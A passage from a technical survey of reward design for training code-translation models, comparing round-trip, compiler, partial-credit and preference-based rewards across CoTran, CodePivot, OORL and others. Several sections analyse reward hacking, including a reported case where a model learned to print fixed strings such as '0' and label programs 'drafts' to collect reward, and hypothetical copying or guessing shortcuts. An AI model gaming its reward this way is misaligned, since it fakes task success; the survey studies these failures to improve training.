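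The opposite error is also possible, in which a correct Python translation loses reward because the second model mistranslates it. After SFT, the Python-to-Java model translated only 40.41% of test programs correctly, so this must have been common early in training. Partial credit for the share of tests passed reduces the effect.

Jana and colleagues answer that CoTran also rewards compilation at both steps. They argue that the test result, combined with the two compiler results, correlates with whether the Python translation is equivalent to the source. The compiler feedback catches the missing colon, for which the first model loses 1.19 points in the table, but it doesn't catch the wrong operator, because both the faulty Python and the repaired Java compile.

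It also discourages copying, a more extreme shortcut. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, warn that if training rewards a successful round trip, the first model can learn to repeat its input and the second to copy it back. Java code is not valid Python, so plain copying would lose most of the compiler feedback. However, a Python file with the Java source in a comment would pass the check and could be about the right length. This probably did not happen on any scale, since CoTran's Python translations became more accurate in tests, but the reward does not rule it out.

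To test the round trip as a measure without training on it, Allamanis and colleagues had seven models describe Python functions in English and then rewrite them from the descriptions. The models' round-trip scores correlated strongly (0.96) with their ordinary pass@1 on HumanEval. As with CodeBLEU, that supports using the score to rank models, but not to judge individual translations. In the same experiment, Google's PaLM 2-S rewrote 8.3% of the functions correctly from its own descriptions and 8.5% when the researchers replaced the description with an uninformative placeholder, so the description step can matter very little.

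Some evidence on individual translations also comes from the related task of translating mathematical statements into a formal language. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison in which a round-trip check had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.65 and an alternative had 0.85.

CoTran could have avoided the second translation by converting the tests, as TransCoder-ST did. Conversion works for functions whose inputs and outputs are numbers, strings or lists, and Rozière and colleagues limited their data to such functions. For more complex types, someone has to define how values in one language correspond to values in the other. A round trip avoids that work but makes the reward less reliable.

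### Results and the effect of each term

Jana and colleagues tested CoTran on 1,746 whole programs from AVATAR-TC, their cleaned version of the AVATAR dataset. They ran human-written tests, which CoTran had not used in training, directly on the translations, so the weaknesses of the round trip do not inflate the results. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed all tests ("correct") and the percentage that compiled.

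| System | Python to Java: correct | Python to Java: compiled | Java to Python: correct | Java to Python: compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 after SFT | 33.79 | 68.84 | 40.95 | 92.84 |
| PPOCoder | 37.11 | 59.62 | 44.27 | 93.47 |
| CoTran after SFT | 40.41 | 73.63 | 44.52 | 96.12 |
| Compiler feedback, PPO only | 42.78 | 74.80 | 47.02 | 96.56 |
| Compiler feedback, PPO and SFT | 45.93 | 75.77 | 49.83 | 96.79 |
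| Compiler and test feedback, PPO only | 43.92 | 75.14 | 50.45 | 96.79 |
| Compiler and test feedback, PPO and SFT | 48.68 | 76.98 | 53.89 | 97.14 |

The full system translated 48.68% of programs correctly from Python to Java, and 76.98% of its translations compiled. More than a third of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong.

Test feedback accounts for only 2.75 points, or 48 programs, of the 14.89-point gain over ordinary CodeT5. The largest part, 6.62 points, came from changing the tokenizer to keep each keyword and operator in one piece, before any reinforcement learning. Compiler feedback with alternating SFT added 5.52 points, and test feedback added the rest. Without the SFT rounds, test feedback added only 1.14 points, or 20 programs, which could be chance. It helped more from Java to Python, adding 4.06 points with the SFT rounds and 3.43 without.

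Even these gains may not all come from the tests. Jana and colleagues trained each model separately when they used compiler feedback alone. When they added the tests, they trained the two models in a loop, so the Python-to-Java model also trained on Python written by another model. They did not train a version with test feedback alone or one without the length guard, so the separate effects of these parts remain unknown.

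CoTran's higher scores than PPOCoder's are also hard to attribute to its reward, because its tokenizer gave it a better model to start from. Jana and colleagues present the scores as evidence that a graded compiler reward works better than a pass-or-fail one. If PPOCoder started from ordinary CodeT5, its reward added 3.32 points of correctness in each direction. CoTran's compiler feedback with PPO alone added 2.37 points from Python to Java and 2.50 from Java to Python. The graded reward does look better for compilation from Python to Java, where CoTran gained 1.17 points and PPOCoder lost 9.22.

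All of these models are small by later standards. GPT-3.5, which Jana and colleagues used without further training, translated 76.06% of the programs correctly from Java to Python. It translated just 21.65% correctly from Python to Java, mainly because only 24.97% of its output compiled.

### IBM's tests for COBOL programs

CoTran's programs come from coding contests and exercises, and mostly read input and print a result. Business software also calls databases and other programs, which a test environment may not be able to reach. *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM handles this in watsonx Code Assistant for Z, which uses a language model to translate COBOL to Java. IBM uses the tests mainly to check finished translations, but the results also help it improve the model.

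One of their examples is a COBOL paragraph (a named block of code, roughly like a function) that adds a customer to a database. It has four paths, two of which run only if the database reports an error. Testing those on a real database would mean making it fail on purpose. IBM's tool replaces the database instead:

1. Symbolic execution treats the database's reply as one more input. The solver picks a status code of zero for the paths on which the call succeeds and a non-zero code for the others.
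2. The COBOL program runs on a mainframe under a debugger. At the database call, the debugger skips the call and inserts the chosen status code. It records the program's outputs and the values that the program would have sent to the database.
3. The tool works out which Java calls correspond to the COBOL call. It then generates a Java test with a mock, a stand-in for the database that gives the same reply.
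4. The test compares the Java program's outputs, and the values it sends to the mock, with the recorded ones.

For this paragraph, the tool generated four tests with 22 assertions, 19 of which checked values being sent to the database. The Java translation passed all four tests. A test that compared only the final outputs would miss a translation that stored the wrong name.

In another program, the tests found a mistake in a loop. The COBOL loop runs until a flag equals "Y", but the Java version ran only while the flag equalled "N". The two behave the same if the flag is always "Y" or "N". The solver was not limited to those values and generated a different one, so both tests failed. Hans and colleagues count this as a translation error. As with the factorial function, whether it matters in practice depends on which values occur when the program runs.

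IBM's tests reached every branch in 43 of 51 COBOL paragraphs that had more than one path. On a much larger internal collection, they reached every branch in 87,725 of 94,524 paragraphs (92.8%), but most of those paragraphs have only one path, which any test covers. Some COBOL paths have no Java counterpart to test. A COBOL program can react differently to each database error code, whereas the translated Java code receives a general exception for any error.

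Such tests could also supply a training reward, because the COBOL program needs to run only once per test and the Java tests run on ordinary computers. However, the tool would have to match the external calls again for every candidate, because each translation may call the database differently. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at American Express that needs no mainframe. It runs both the COBOL and the Java program on ordinary hardware with mocks, while an AI agent searches for inputs that reach new branches. On an internal program modelled on production code, it reached 91.90% of branches.

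## CodePivot: how much credit to give for passing some tests

A translation that passes seven of eight tests is wrong, but it may need only a small fix. Where tests exist, PPOCoder's execution signal treats it like a program that fails all eight, while CoTran would give it most of the credit. CodePivot compares four ways of turning the share of tests passed into a reward. Its model improved most with a formula that gives generous credit for partial success, though other experiments cast doubt on whether this holds in general.

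### The case for execution

Masud and colleagues call execution the "natural primary reward" for code translation, because the goal is to preserve behaviour and execution checks this directly. Compilers and tests also give the same result every time, whereas a learned evaluator's scores can drift as models change. They advise starting with the most faithful check a task allows and adding other signals only where that check is too sparse or too resource-intensive.

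They are wary of simply adding those signals up, because in a fixed sum like PPOCoder's, similarity to a reference can make up for failed tests. They prefer rewards that count the secondary signal only after the tests pass. Posterior-GRPO, one of their examples, rewards a model's reasoning only if the resulting program works.

Sparse rewards remain a problem, and CodePivot lists them among the recurring failures of execution-based training. Giving partial credit for tests passed is an attractive remedy because it needs no reference translation or reward model.

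### Two ways to get tests in many languages

CodePivot's tests come from running Python programs on inputs that a language model wrote. Li and colleagues started with PyEdu-R, a collection of about 369,000 Python files. After dropping programs with inconsistent outputs, they had about a million translation tasks from Python into nine other languages.

All inputs and outputs are in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, so the same tests work in every language. However, each translation must also read JSON correctly, which takes a different library in most of the languages. A translation with correct logic may fail every test because it misreads its input.

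CodePivot covers ten languages, which give 90 translation directions, but it trains on only the nine that start from Python. Its reinforcement learning stage used 7,200 tasks, 800 for each target language, and took about 50 hours on eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning also improved pass@1 in 80 of the 81 directions that start from another language and left one unchanged, with an average gain of 9.94 percentage points.

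BootTrans converts existing tests instead. In *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 5,584 Python programs with about eight tests each and converted the tests to Java and C++ using MultiPL-E, a tool that rewrites Python tests from fixed templates. Only 0.2% of the tests failed to convert. Templates suit tests that call a function and compare its result with a simple value, whereas CodePivot's method can test whole programs.

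BootTrans uses a pass-or-fail reward. A translation that passes every test joins a pool of new source programs and keeps the same tests, so the model also practises translating from Java and C++. On HumanEval-X, this training raised the average pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, from 64.33% to 74.70%. Without the pool, the average was 70.73%. A false pass puts a wrong program into the pool, but the damage is limited because translations of pool programs never enter the pool.

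The BootTrans experiments also varied the number of tests. The average stayed at 74.70% with a random half of the tests and fell to 72.66% with a quarter, about two per program. Halving the tests moved the scores for individual translation directions by as much as five points either way, so the two-point drop may be partly chance.

For comparison, the BootTrans paper applied CoTran's method to the same model and data and got an average of 64.03%, slightly below the untrained model. The paper attributes this to CoTran's round trip rewarding wrong translations, but the result comes from a competing team's re-implementation of CoTran.

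### Four reward shapes

If x is the share of tests that a translation passes, the four rewards in the CodePivot comparison are:

- pass-or-fail: 1 if x = 1, otherwise 0
- linear: x
- convex: (λ^x − 1) / (λ − 1)
- concave: (1 − λ^(−x)) / (1 − λ^(−1))

The constant λ is greater than 1 and sets how strongly the last two curves bend. All four formulas give 0 for passing no tests and 1 for passing all of them. CodePivot also adds a constant for following the required output format, which cancels out within a group if every candidate follows it. With λ = 10 as an illustration, the rewards are:

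| Reward | 10% of tests passed | 50% passed | 90% passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Convex | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Concave | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1 |

The concave reward increases most over the first few tests passed and adds only 0.03 for the last tenth. The convex reward does the reverse. As λ grows, the convex formula approaches a pass-or-fail reward, while the concave one approaches full reward for passing a single test. Li and colleagues chose the concave formula for CodePivot and call it the Aggressive-Partial-Functional reward.

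GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group. For three candidates that pass none, half and all of the tests, the advantages are:

| Reward | Passes none | Passes half | Passes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Convex | −0.97 | −0.41 | +1.38 |
| Linear | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Concave | −1.38 | +0.41 | +0.97 |

Under the concave reward, training makes the half-right program more likely, even though the group contains a correct one. The convex reward makes the half-right program less likely, and the linear reward does not change its likelihood.

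The shape of the reward curve makes no difference when a group contains only two different results. If one candidate in eight passes half the tests and the other seven pass none, it gets an advantage of +2.65 under the linear, convex and concave rewards alike, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. A pass-or-fail reward gives all eight candidates zero. Any benefit of the concave reward over the linear one must therefore come from groups with at least three different results.

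### The comparison on 900 tasks

Li and colleagues trained four copies of the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, changing only the reward. They then tested each copy on 100 Python programs per target language, three times over, and averaged the results. The table gives pass@1 in per cent:

| Target language | Before RL | Pass-or-fail | Convex | Linear | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
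| C++ | 56.67 | 65.00 | 61.33 | 62.67 | 68.67 |
| Java | 54.67 | 66.33 | 65.67 | 67.00 | 70.00 |
| C# | 54.67 | 61.67 | 67.67 | 66.33 | 69.00 |
| JavaScript | 65.33 | 69.00 | 69.33 | 66.00 | 74.33 |
| Go | 43.00 | 57.00 | 56.00 | 58.33 | 59.00 |
| Rust | 40.33 | 51.00 | 47.67 | 53.67 | 49.67 |
| Perl | 64.00 | 70.33 | 74.00 | 69.33 | 72.00 |
| Ruby | 65.67 | 76.67 | 78.33 | 80.67 | 84.00 |
| Haskell | 23.33 | 28.00 | 28.00 | 27.33 | 35.33 |
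| All 900 tasks | 51.96 | 60.56 | 60.89 | 61.26 | 64.67 |

The concave reward gained 12.71 points over the starting model and came first in seven of nine languages. The other three rewards finished within 0.7 points (about six tasks) of one another. So giving partial credit in proportion to the tests passed, or less than in proportion, hardly improved on a pass-or-fail reward.

The lead over the linear reward is 3.41 points, or about 31 of the 900 tasks. With that many tasks, the chance selection of tasks can shift each score by about three points either way, but the comparison is more precise than that because every model was tested on the same tasks. The result is promising but needs repeating, because reinforcement learning runs often differ and testing each model three times does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

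Rust is the clearest exception, since the concave reward scored four points below the linear one. Li and colleagues suggest that Rust's complex syntax makes it hard to turn a partly correct program into a correct one, so extra credit for partial passes doesn't help. But the convex reward did worst in Rust, and if their explanation were right, it should have done relatively well, because only the pass-or-fail reward gives less credit for partial passes. With 100 tasks per language, the Rust result may be noise.

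CodePivot's explanation for Haskell has a similar problem. The concave reward added 12 points there and the linear reward only four, and CodePivot attributes this to the model's weak start in Haskell. But the concave reward's largest advantage over the linear reward, 8.33 points, came in JavaScript, where the model's starting score was almost its highest in any language. In Rust and Go, the next weakest languages, the concave reward was worse than the linear reward or barely better.

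Li and colleagues also show that the concave formula gave the highest average reward for most of training. This is weak evidence, because the concave formula gives a higher reward than the others for the same partly correct program.

Most of the model's ability came from SFT, which raised the share of these tasks it solved from 3.56% to 51.96%. Its final score of 64.67% is higher than the 59.33% of DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for these tasks.

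### Does a partial pass mean that the logic is nearly right?

Li and colleagues base the concave reward on the hypothesis that a program that passes no tests lacks the main logic, while one that passes some has nearly all of it and misses only a few special cases. Going from passing no tests to passing some would then be the hard step and deserve the most reward.

The broken `min_element` translation passes no tests and `A[0]` can pass many, so together they contradict both halves of this claim. How much that matters depends on how common such cases are.

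*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for programs written from descriptions. It examined 392 problems for which none of a model's 16 candidate programs passed every test. DeepSeek-R1 compared each candidate with a correct solution and judged whether a small fix would repair it or whether it took a wrong approach, such as a different algorithm or a method that was too slow. For 318 problems, the candidates included both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one.

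In one problem, the program must compute, for every position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that relies on dividing huge integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. A program with a better approach but one logical error scored lower, so the reward favoured the approach that could not pass every test. In 225 of the 392 problems, GRPO would have encouraged at least one program with a wrong approach while discouraging a fixable one. These figures depend on one model's judgement, and a different algorithm is not always worse.

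The same researchers also compared the linear reward with pass-or-fail in four training set-ups, using three models and two algorithms. The linear reward often learned faster at first, but by the end its average pass@1 was between 2.2 points lower and 0.3 points higher than pass-or-fail's. When the models had 16 attempts per problem, pass-or-fail led in all four set-ups, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Starting with the linear reward and switching to pass-or-fail after a third of the training did not reliably help.

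To see why, Li, Liu and colleagues measured whether a single training update would make a known correct solution more likely. In groups where no candidate passed every test, the linear reward had almost no effect. Its partial credit produced nonzero advantages, but these largely cancelled out because some candidates pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away.

This agrees with the CodePivot comparison, in which linear and pass-or-fail rewards were also nearly equal, but it does not test the concave reward. Partial credit may also suit translation better than writing code from a description, because the source program already contains a working algorithm. A model that follows it closely is more likely to make local mistakes, such as rounding a division differently, and less likely to choose a hopeless approach. The CodePivot results do not test this directly. Doing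 so would require counting how many partly correct translations need only a small repair.

### When guessing pays

Partial credit can also reward a program that ignores its input. Suppose the source program checks whether a number is prime, and the correct answer is "no" in six of the eight tests. A translation that always returns "no" passes those six. A second translation has the right algorithm but wrongly counts 1 as prime, so it passes seven.

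| Reward (λ = 10) | Always "no" (6 of 8) | One mistake (7 of 8) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convex | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Concave | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The concave reward scores the guess almost as high as the nearly correct program. Suppose a group contains the guess, one fully correct translation and six programs that do not compile. Under the concave reward, the guess gets an advantage of +1.63 and the correct translation gets +1.83. Under the linear reward, they get +1.38 and +2.03. Under pass-or-fail, the guess gets −0.38.

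A model can gain by guessing when a program has few possible outputs, one of them dominates the tests, and most other candidates fail completely. Guessing is unlikely to work for a program that returns a long sorted list. CodePivot's source programs have more than 50 lines, and many probably produce outputs that are hard to guess. However, the language model that writes the test inputs is told to include edge cases, for which many programs return zero, an empty list or an error message. One safeguard would be to first run a few programs that each return a fixed output on each test suite, and discard any suite on which they score well.

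Models do learn this kind of shortcut. *Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment that trained Qwen 3 4B to solve programming-contest problems in Lua. A program received 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for running without an error but printing the wrong output. The model began to print fixed strings such as "0", often calling the program a "draft", and it achieved fewer full passes than a comparison model. This case is more extreme than CodePivot's because the 0.2 was for running rather than for passing tests. Under CodePivot's reward, printing "0" earns nothing unless some test expects it. The reward in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) can be exploited in the same way as the Lua one. It gives 0.6 to any Python program that runs and prints something, and only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests passed.

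### Easy tests and hard tests

Even without guessing, the share of tests passed may mostly measure how a program handles easy inputs. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a test easy if more than 80% of a model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems, over 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training. A program can then score well without solving the difficult part. In the paper's experiments on contest problems, rewarding the plain share of tests passed led to a lower final pass@1 than a pass-or-fail reward.

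Their remedy, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight:

weight = exp(−α · ρ) / crowding

Here ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and α is a positive constant, so tests that few programs pass count for more. Crowding measures how many other tests have a similar ρ, and accounting for it stops many easy tests from dominating the total. VeRPO adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite. It improved pass@1 by up to 8.83 points over the methods it was compared with.

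This is nearly the opposite of the concave reward. The first tests that a program passes are usually the easy ones, and CodePivot rewards those most. Each approach could suit different models. A model whose translations often fail every test may benefit from credit for any working program, while one that already passes most tests needs an incentive to pass the rest. The two experiments differ in task, model and algorithm, so they don't show which approach is better. Weighting by difficulty also doesn't always help. Li, Liu and colleagues tried a simpler version with three fixed levels of difficulty and got 40.4% pass@1, against 40.6% for pass-or-fail.

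### EffiReasonTrans: tests passed plus a length term

In *EffiReasonTrans*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the linear reward and add a second term to keep the output short, because models that write out their reasoning before translating are slow. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 3,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 wrote and that passed tests. The examples came from 180 functions with at least ten tests each, and the tests covered more than 95% of the code on average.

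In the reinforcement learning stage, a translation that passes six of ten tests earns 0.6. The length term is highest when the output is as long as the reference and falls as the output gets longer, up to a set tolerance such as 20%. Beyond that tolerance it is 0.1, and it is zero if the output is shorter than the reference or exceeds a fixed maximum.

Masud and colleagues warn about this kind of sum. If both terms count equally, an output of exactly the right length that fails every test gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct translation slightly shorter than the reference. Adding the length term only for translations that pass all tests would avoid this.

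The researchers tested the model on six directions, with and without each training stage. The figures are the percentage of functions that passed all tests:

| Direction | Before training | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 56.68 | 50.86 | 71.34 | 72.20 |
| C++ to Java | 38.17 | 39.42 | 45.44 | 47.30 |
| Python to C++ | 26.55 | 25.48 | 29.55 | 39.61 |
| C++ to Python | 54.31 | 49.14 | 63.15 | 64.22 |
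| Python to Java | 33.20 | 35.89 | 42.74 | 45.85 |
| Java to C++ | 41.97 | 41.97 | 44.97 | 50.54 |

Reinforcement learning after SFT helped in every translation direction, by 0.86 to 10.06 points. Without SFT, it lowered accuracy in three directions, so partial credit did not make up for skipping SFT. Wang and colleagues did not train a version with a pass-or-fail reward or one without the length term, so the table cannot show whether partial credit or the length term was a good choice.

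The length term seems to have done little. Average output length across the six directions fell from 1,347 tokens to 1,185 with SFT alone and to 1,171 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made outputs longer in two directions. In a system that repairs translations over two rounds of test feedback, the trained model was more accurate than the untrained model in all six directions but wrote longer outputs in five.

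## OORL: pass-or-fail rewards combined with group preferences

CodePivot and EffiReasonTrans refine the test reward by giving credit for partial success. OORL keeps it pass-or-fail and adds a second training signal from a compiler. *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (Wu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses translation mainly to teach a model more languages. Models tend to write better Python and C++ than Bash or Haskell. A model that can accurately translate its Python into Haskell should also be able to solve in Haskell the problems it can already solve in Python.

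### The test reward and why it is coarse

The first part of OORL is online reinforcement learning. A translation receives a reward of 1 if it follows the requested format, compiles and passes the unit tests, and 0 otherwise. OORL uses the REINFORCE++ algorithm, which, like GRPO, omits PPO's second network.

Wu, Ming and colleagues call this reward coarse because it scores the whole program once and provides no "process-level supervision". If a translation fails because of one wrong line, training also discourages the correct lines. In slides on the same work, Wu adds that the reward cannot distinguish between valid implementations. This objection is weaker, since two correct translations should earn the same reward if the goal is functional equivalence.

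The second part, Group Equivalent Preference Optimisation (GEPO), is a separate exercise in which the model reads a C program and learns to prefer compiler code that behaves the same way over compiler code that does not. Because the examples are fixed in advance, the model can learn from them even when all its translations fail their tests. The test reward itself remains pass-or-fail, so a translation that passes seven of eight tests still earns zero.

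Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, with a weight of 1 for the test reward and 0.01 for GEPO. The two losses can produce gradients of very different sizes, so the weights alone don't determine how much GEPO influences training.

### Groups built from compiler output

Most compilers convert source code into an intermediate representation (IR), a lower-level language used inside the compiler, before generating machine code. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has one IR for many source languages and types of processor, and optimises programs in this form. Every value in LLVM's IR has a fixed type, such as a 32-bit integer, and loops become jumps between blocks of instructions.

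Wu, Ming and colleagues illustrate their groups with a C function that uses a loop to add up the integers from 0 to n − 1. LLVM recognises the sum and replaces the loop with a formula, n(n − 1)/2. With new names and added comments, one version of the IR is:

```llvm
%m = call i32 @llvm.smax.i32(i32 %n, i32 0)  ; n, or 0 if n is negative
%a = zext i32 %m to i33                      ; widen to 33 bits
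%b = add i32 %m, -1
%c = zext i32 %b to i33
%p = mul i33 %a, %c                          ; n(n - 1)
%h = lshr i33 %p, 1                          ; divide by 2
%r = trunc i33 %h to i32                     ; back to 32 bits
ret i32 %r
```

A different optimisation setting produces a longer version that gives the same result. It checks with a branch whether n is positive and then computes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + n − 1. These two IRs form the group of "winners". They are labelled as equivalent because compiler optimisations are supposed to preserve behaviour, and no person or test confirms the label. The programs come from *SLTrans* (2024), a dataset of accepted solutions to programming contests with their LLVM IR, compiled for either small size or speed.

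The "losers" are altered copies of the winners. Wu, Ming and colleagues do not say how they altered the copies or whether they checked that the altered code behaves differently. In their example, one loser is the IR above without the `trunc` line, and the other is the same IR without the first `zext` line.

They chose IR partly because they believe that its detailed, low-level operations are much easier for language models to understand than high-level code. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, found that models without special training struggle with IR, though they did not compare it with high-level code. They compiled 164 C++ programs to LLVM IR and tested five models on the result. GPT-4 did best at reconstructing the possible paths through a program, but got only 39 of the 164 completely right. When it turned the IR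 back into C++, only 10 to 15 programs passed all their tests, depending on the optimisation level. The models often skipped instructions and guessed what loops did.

These were older models, and their poor results are not evidence against training on IR, which Jiang and colleagues recommend. A losing example with a missing instruction may even help train a model that tends to skip instructions.

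### From pairs to groups: the GEPO loss

Where DPO compares two outputs, GEPO compares the average of the winners with the average of the losers and adds a penalty if the winners' scores differ:

loss = −log σ( β · (mean of r over winners − mean of r over losers) ) + λ · β² · (variance of r over winners)

- r is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, log(π/π₀), for one IR given the C program.
- β and σ have the same roles as in DPO.
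- The variance is the sum of the squared differences from the winners' mean, divided by the number of winners minus one.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. OORL uses λ = 1.

With one winner and one loser, the first term is exactly the DPO loss. The second term applies only when there are at least two winners. Wu, Ming and colleagues derive it from a constraint that keeps the variance of the winners' rewards below a small threshold. They then turn the constraint into a penalty, which discourages large differences between those rewards but does not rule them out.

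Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +3 for the longer equivalent IR, +1 for the shorter one and −2 for the version without `trunc`. Let β be 0.1. The winners' mean is 2, so the difference inside σ is 0.1 · (2 + 2) = 0.4 and the first term is 0.513. The winners' variance is 2, so the second term is 0.01 · 2 = 0.02 and the total loss is 0.533. If both winners had a log-ratio of +2, the second term would be zero and the loss would fall to 0.513.

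The penalty considerably changes the direction of training, even though it looks small. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three log-ratios up or down, as measured by its negative gradient. The DPO column averages over the two possible pairs of a winner and the loser.

| IR | Log-ratio now | Push from DPO | Push from GEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, longer | +3 | +0.019 | 0.000 |
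| Equivalent, shorter | +1 | +0.021 | +0.040 |
| Not equivalent | −2 | −0.040 | −0.040 |

DPO raises both winners by about the same amount, so the gap between them closes only slowly. GEPO leaves the longer one unchanged and puts all the upward push on the shorter one. If the winners were further apart, at +5 and −1, GEPO would lower the first one even though it is correct.

The penalty applies to changes in the model's probabilities since the start of training, not to the probabilities themselves. If the original model was a thousand times more likely to write one winner than the other, that can remain true without penalty. GEPO therefore does not train the model to write every equivalent version equally often.

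Processing whole groups also takes more GPU memory than processing pairs. Processing the members one at a time would use less memory but slow training.

### Models, benchmarks and results

Wu, Ming and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For the test reward, they used 2,400 problems that involved translating Python and C++ into six languages (Python, C++, Java, PHP, Bash and JavaScript). For GEPO, they used 9,600 groups of C programs and their IRs. Training took one pass through the data on four GPUs.

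The OORL researchers used MultiPL-E, in eight languages, to test writing code from descriptions. To test translation, they built CrossPLEval from 119 contest problems in the TACO dataset. They rewrote the Python solutions by hand in C++, Java and Go, and the tests in ten languages. This gives 3,920 tasks with at least five tests each, from four source languages into eleven target languages.

The table gives pass@1 in per cent for the original model and three ways of training it:

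| Training | MultiPL-E | CrossPLEval, from Python | From C++ | From Java | From Go | CrossPLEval average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.06 | 40.60 | 57.25 | 55.32 | 50.65 | 50.96 |
| Test reward | 73.60 | 47.56 | 63.26 | 62.13 | 60.87 | 58.46 |
| Test reward and DPO | 73.48 | 50.93 | 62.93 | 62.80 | 58.15 | 58.70 |
| Test reward and GEPO (OORL) | 76.31 | 52.99 | 67.52 | 66.76 | 65.33 | 63.15 |

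The test reward accounted for 8.54 of the 11.25 points gained on MultiPL-E and 7.50 of the 12.19 on CrossPLEval. Adding GEPO contributed the other 2.71 and 4.69 points. On CrossPLEval, GEPO led to about 186 more solved tasks, and translation improved from all four source languages. Adding DPO instead made almost no difference on average, because better translation from Python offset worse translation from Go.

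OORL also improved translation into languages outside its six training languages. For translation from Python, pass@1 rose by an average of 15.5 points in the five new languages (Scala, Go, TypeScript, C# and Haskell) and by 9.3 points in the other five training languages. Translation into Haskell improved from 15.13% to 28.48%, or from about 18 to 34 of 119 tasks. GEPO may have helped, but such transfer doesn't depend on it, since CodePivot's model, trained with only a test reward, also improved in translation directions it was not trained on.

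Some of the overall gain could come from test problems that were also in the training data. Part of the training data comes from APPS. Both APPS and TACO collect contest problems, and Wu, Ming and colleagues do not mention removing problems that occur in both. Any overlap would have helped all three trained versions, so it matters less when comparing them.

### How much of the gain comes from equivalence?

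Wu, Ming and colleagues attribute GEPO's advantage over DPO to its use of functional equivalence. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because GEPO differs from DPO in averaging over a group, in penalising differences between winners and probably in showing the model more IR at each step. The paper doesn't include a run with λ = 0, which would have shown whether the penalty matters. It also has no run with GEPO alone, so the 4.69 points measure what GEPO adds to a model that already trains on tests, and it might add more or less without the tests. Each version seems to have had a single training run, so we don't know how much the scores would vary by chance.

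Exposure to IR may help on its own. *Code Translation with Compiler Representations* (Szafraniec, Rozière and colleagues, 2022) added LLVM IR to the training of a translation model, without preference groups, and increased the number of correct translations by 11% on average. In OORL, however, DPO hardly helped. If its pairs came from the same IR data that GEPO used, which the OORL paper does not specify, exposure alone cannot explain GEPO's gain. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners, combined with the test reward, would have been a useful comparison.

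### Recognising equivalence and producing a working program

To earn the test reward, the model must write a complete translation that runs. GEPO only compares the probabilities of existing IRs, and the first term of its loss depends only on the gap between winners and losers. Log-ratios of −1 for both winners and −5 for the loser give the same GEPO loss as +2 for both winners and −2 for the loser. The model can therefore lower the GEPO loss while becoming less likely to write a correct IR, as long as the probability of the incorrect one falls proportionally more.

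GEPO could still make the model better at telling programs apart, which should help it notice when a translation departs from the source. Wu, Ming and colleagues did not measure this skill directly, for example by checking whether the trained model assigned more probability to the equivalent program in new pairs. The benchmarks measure only whether finished programs pass tests, so they show that GEPO helped but can't show whether this skill was the reason.

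It is also unclear what the model learns from the printed losers. The one without `trunc` calculates the right number but returns a 33-bit value from a function declared to return a 32-bit one. The one without the first `zext` uses a 32-bit value in a 33-bit multiplication. LLVM would reject both programs for mismatched types, so a model could learn to avoid them by checking types, without working out what the code computes. If most of the 9,600 groups contain losers like these, GEPO mainly teaches the model to recognise valid IR, which is closer to what a compiler reward teaches than to functional equivalence.

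A harder losing example would be code that compiles but returns wrong results. For example, changing the −1 in the `add` line to −2 gives n(n − 2)/2, which is the wrong sum for most inputs. Mutation testing, which TransCoder-ST used to select its tests, produces faults of this kind.

A wrong label would probably go unnoticed during training, because OORL never runs the IR. The winners' labels are fairly safe, since errors in a mature compiler are rare. However, C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large for the type. A compiler may assume that these cases never happen, so two optimisation settings can give different results when they do. If one winner is wrong for this reason, the penalty makes the error worse by pulling its score towards that of the correct winner.

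The losers' labels are less certain, because some changes to a program do not affect its behaviour. For example, removing an instruction whose result is never used leaves the program equivalent to the original. GEPO would then train the model to reject a correct program, and the only sign might be a slightly lower benchmark score.

Running the code would catch many of these mistakes. LLVM can compile legal IR into a working program, so the researchers could run winners and losers on the same inputs, discard winners whose outputs don't match, and keep only losers that give a different output. This might drop a few difficult losers that are wrong only in rare cases, but that does little harm compared with training on false labels.

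## TRAVEL: test results and scored reasoning for C-to-Rust translation

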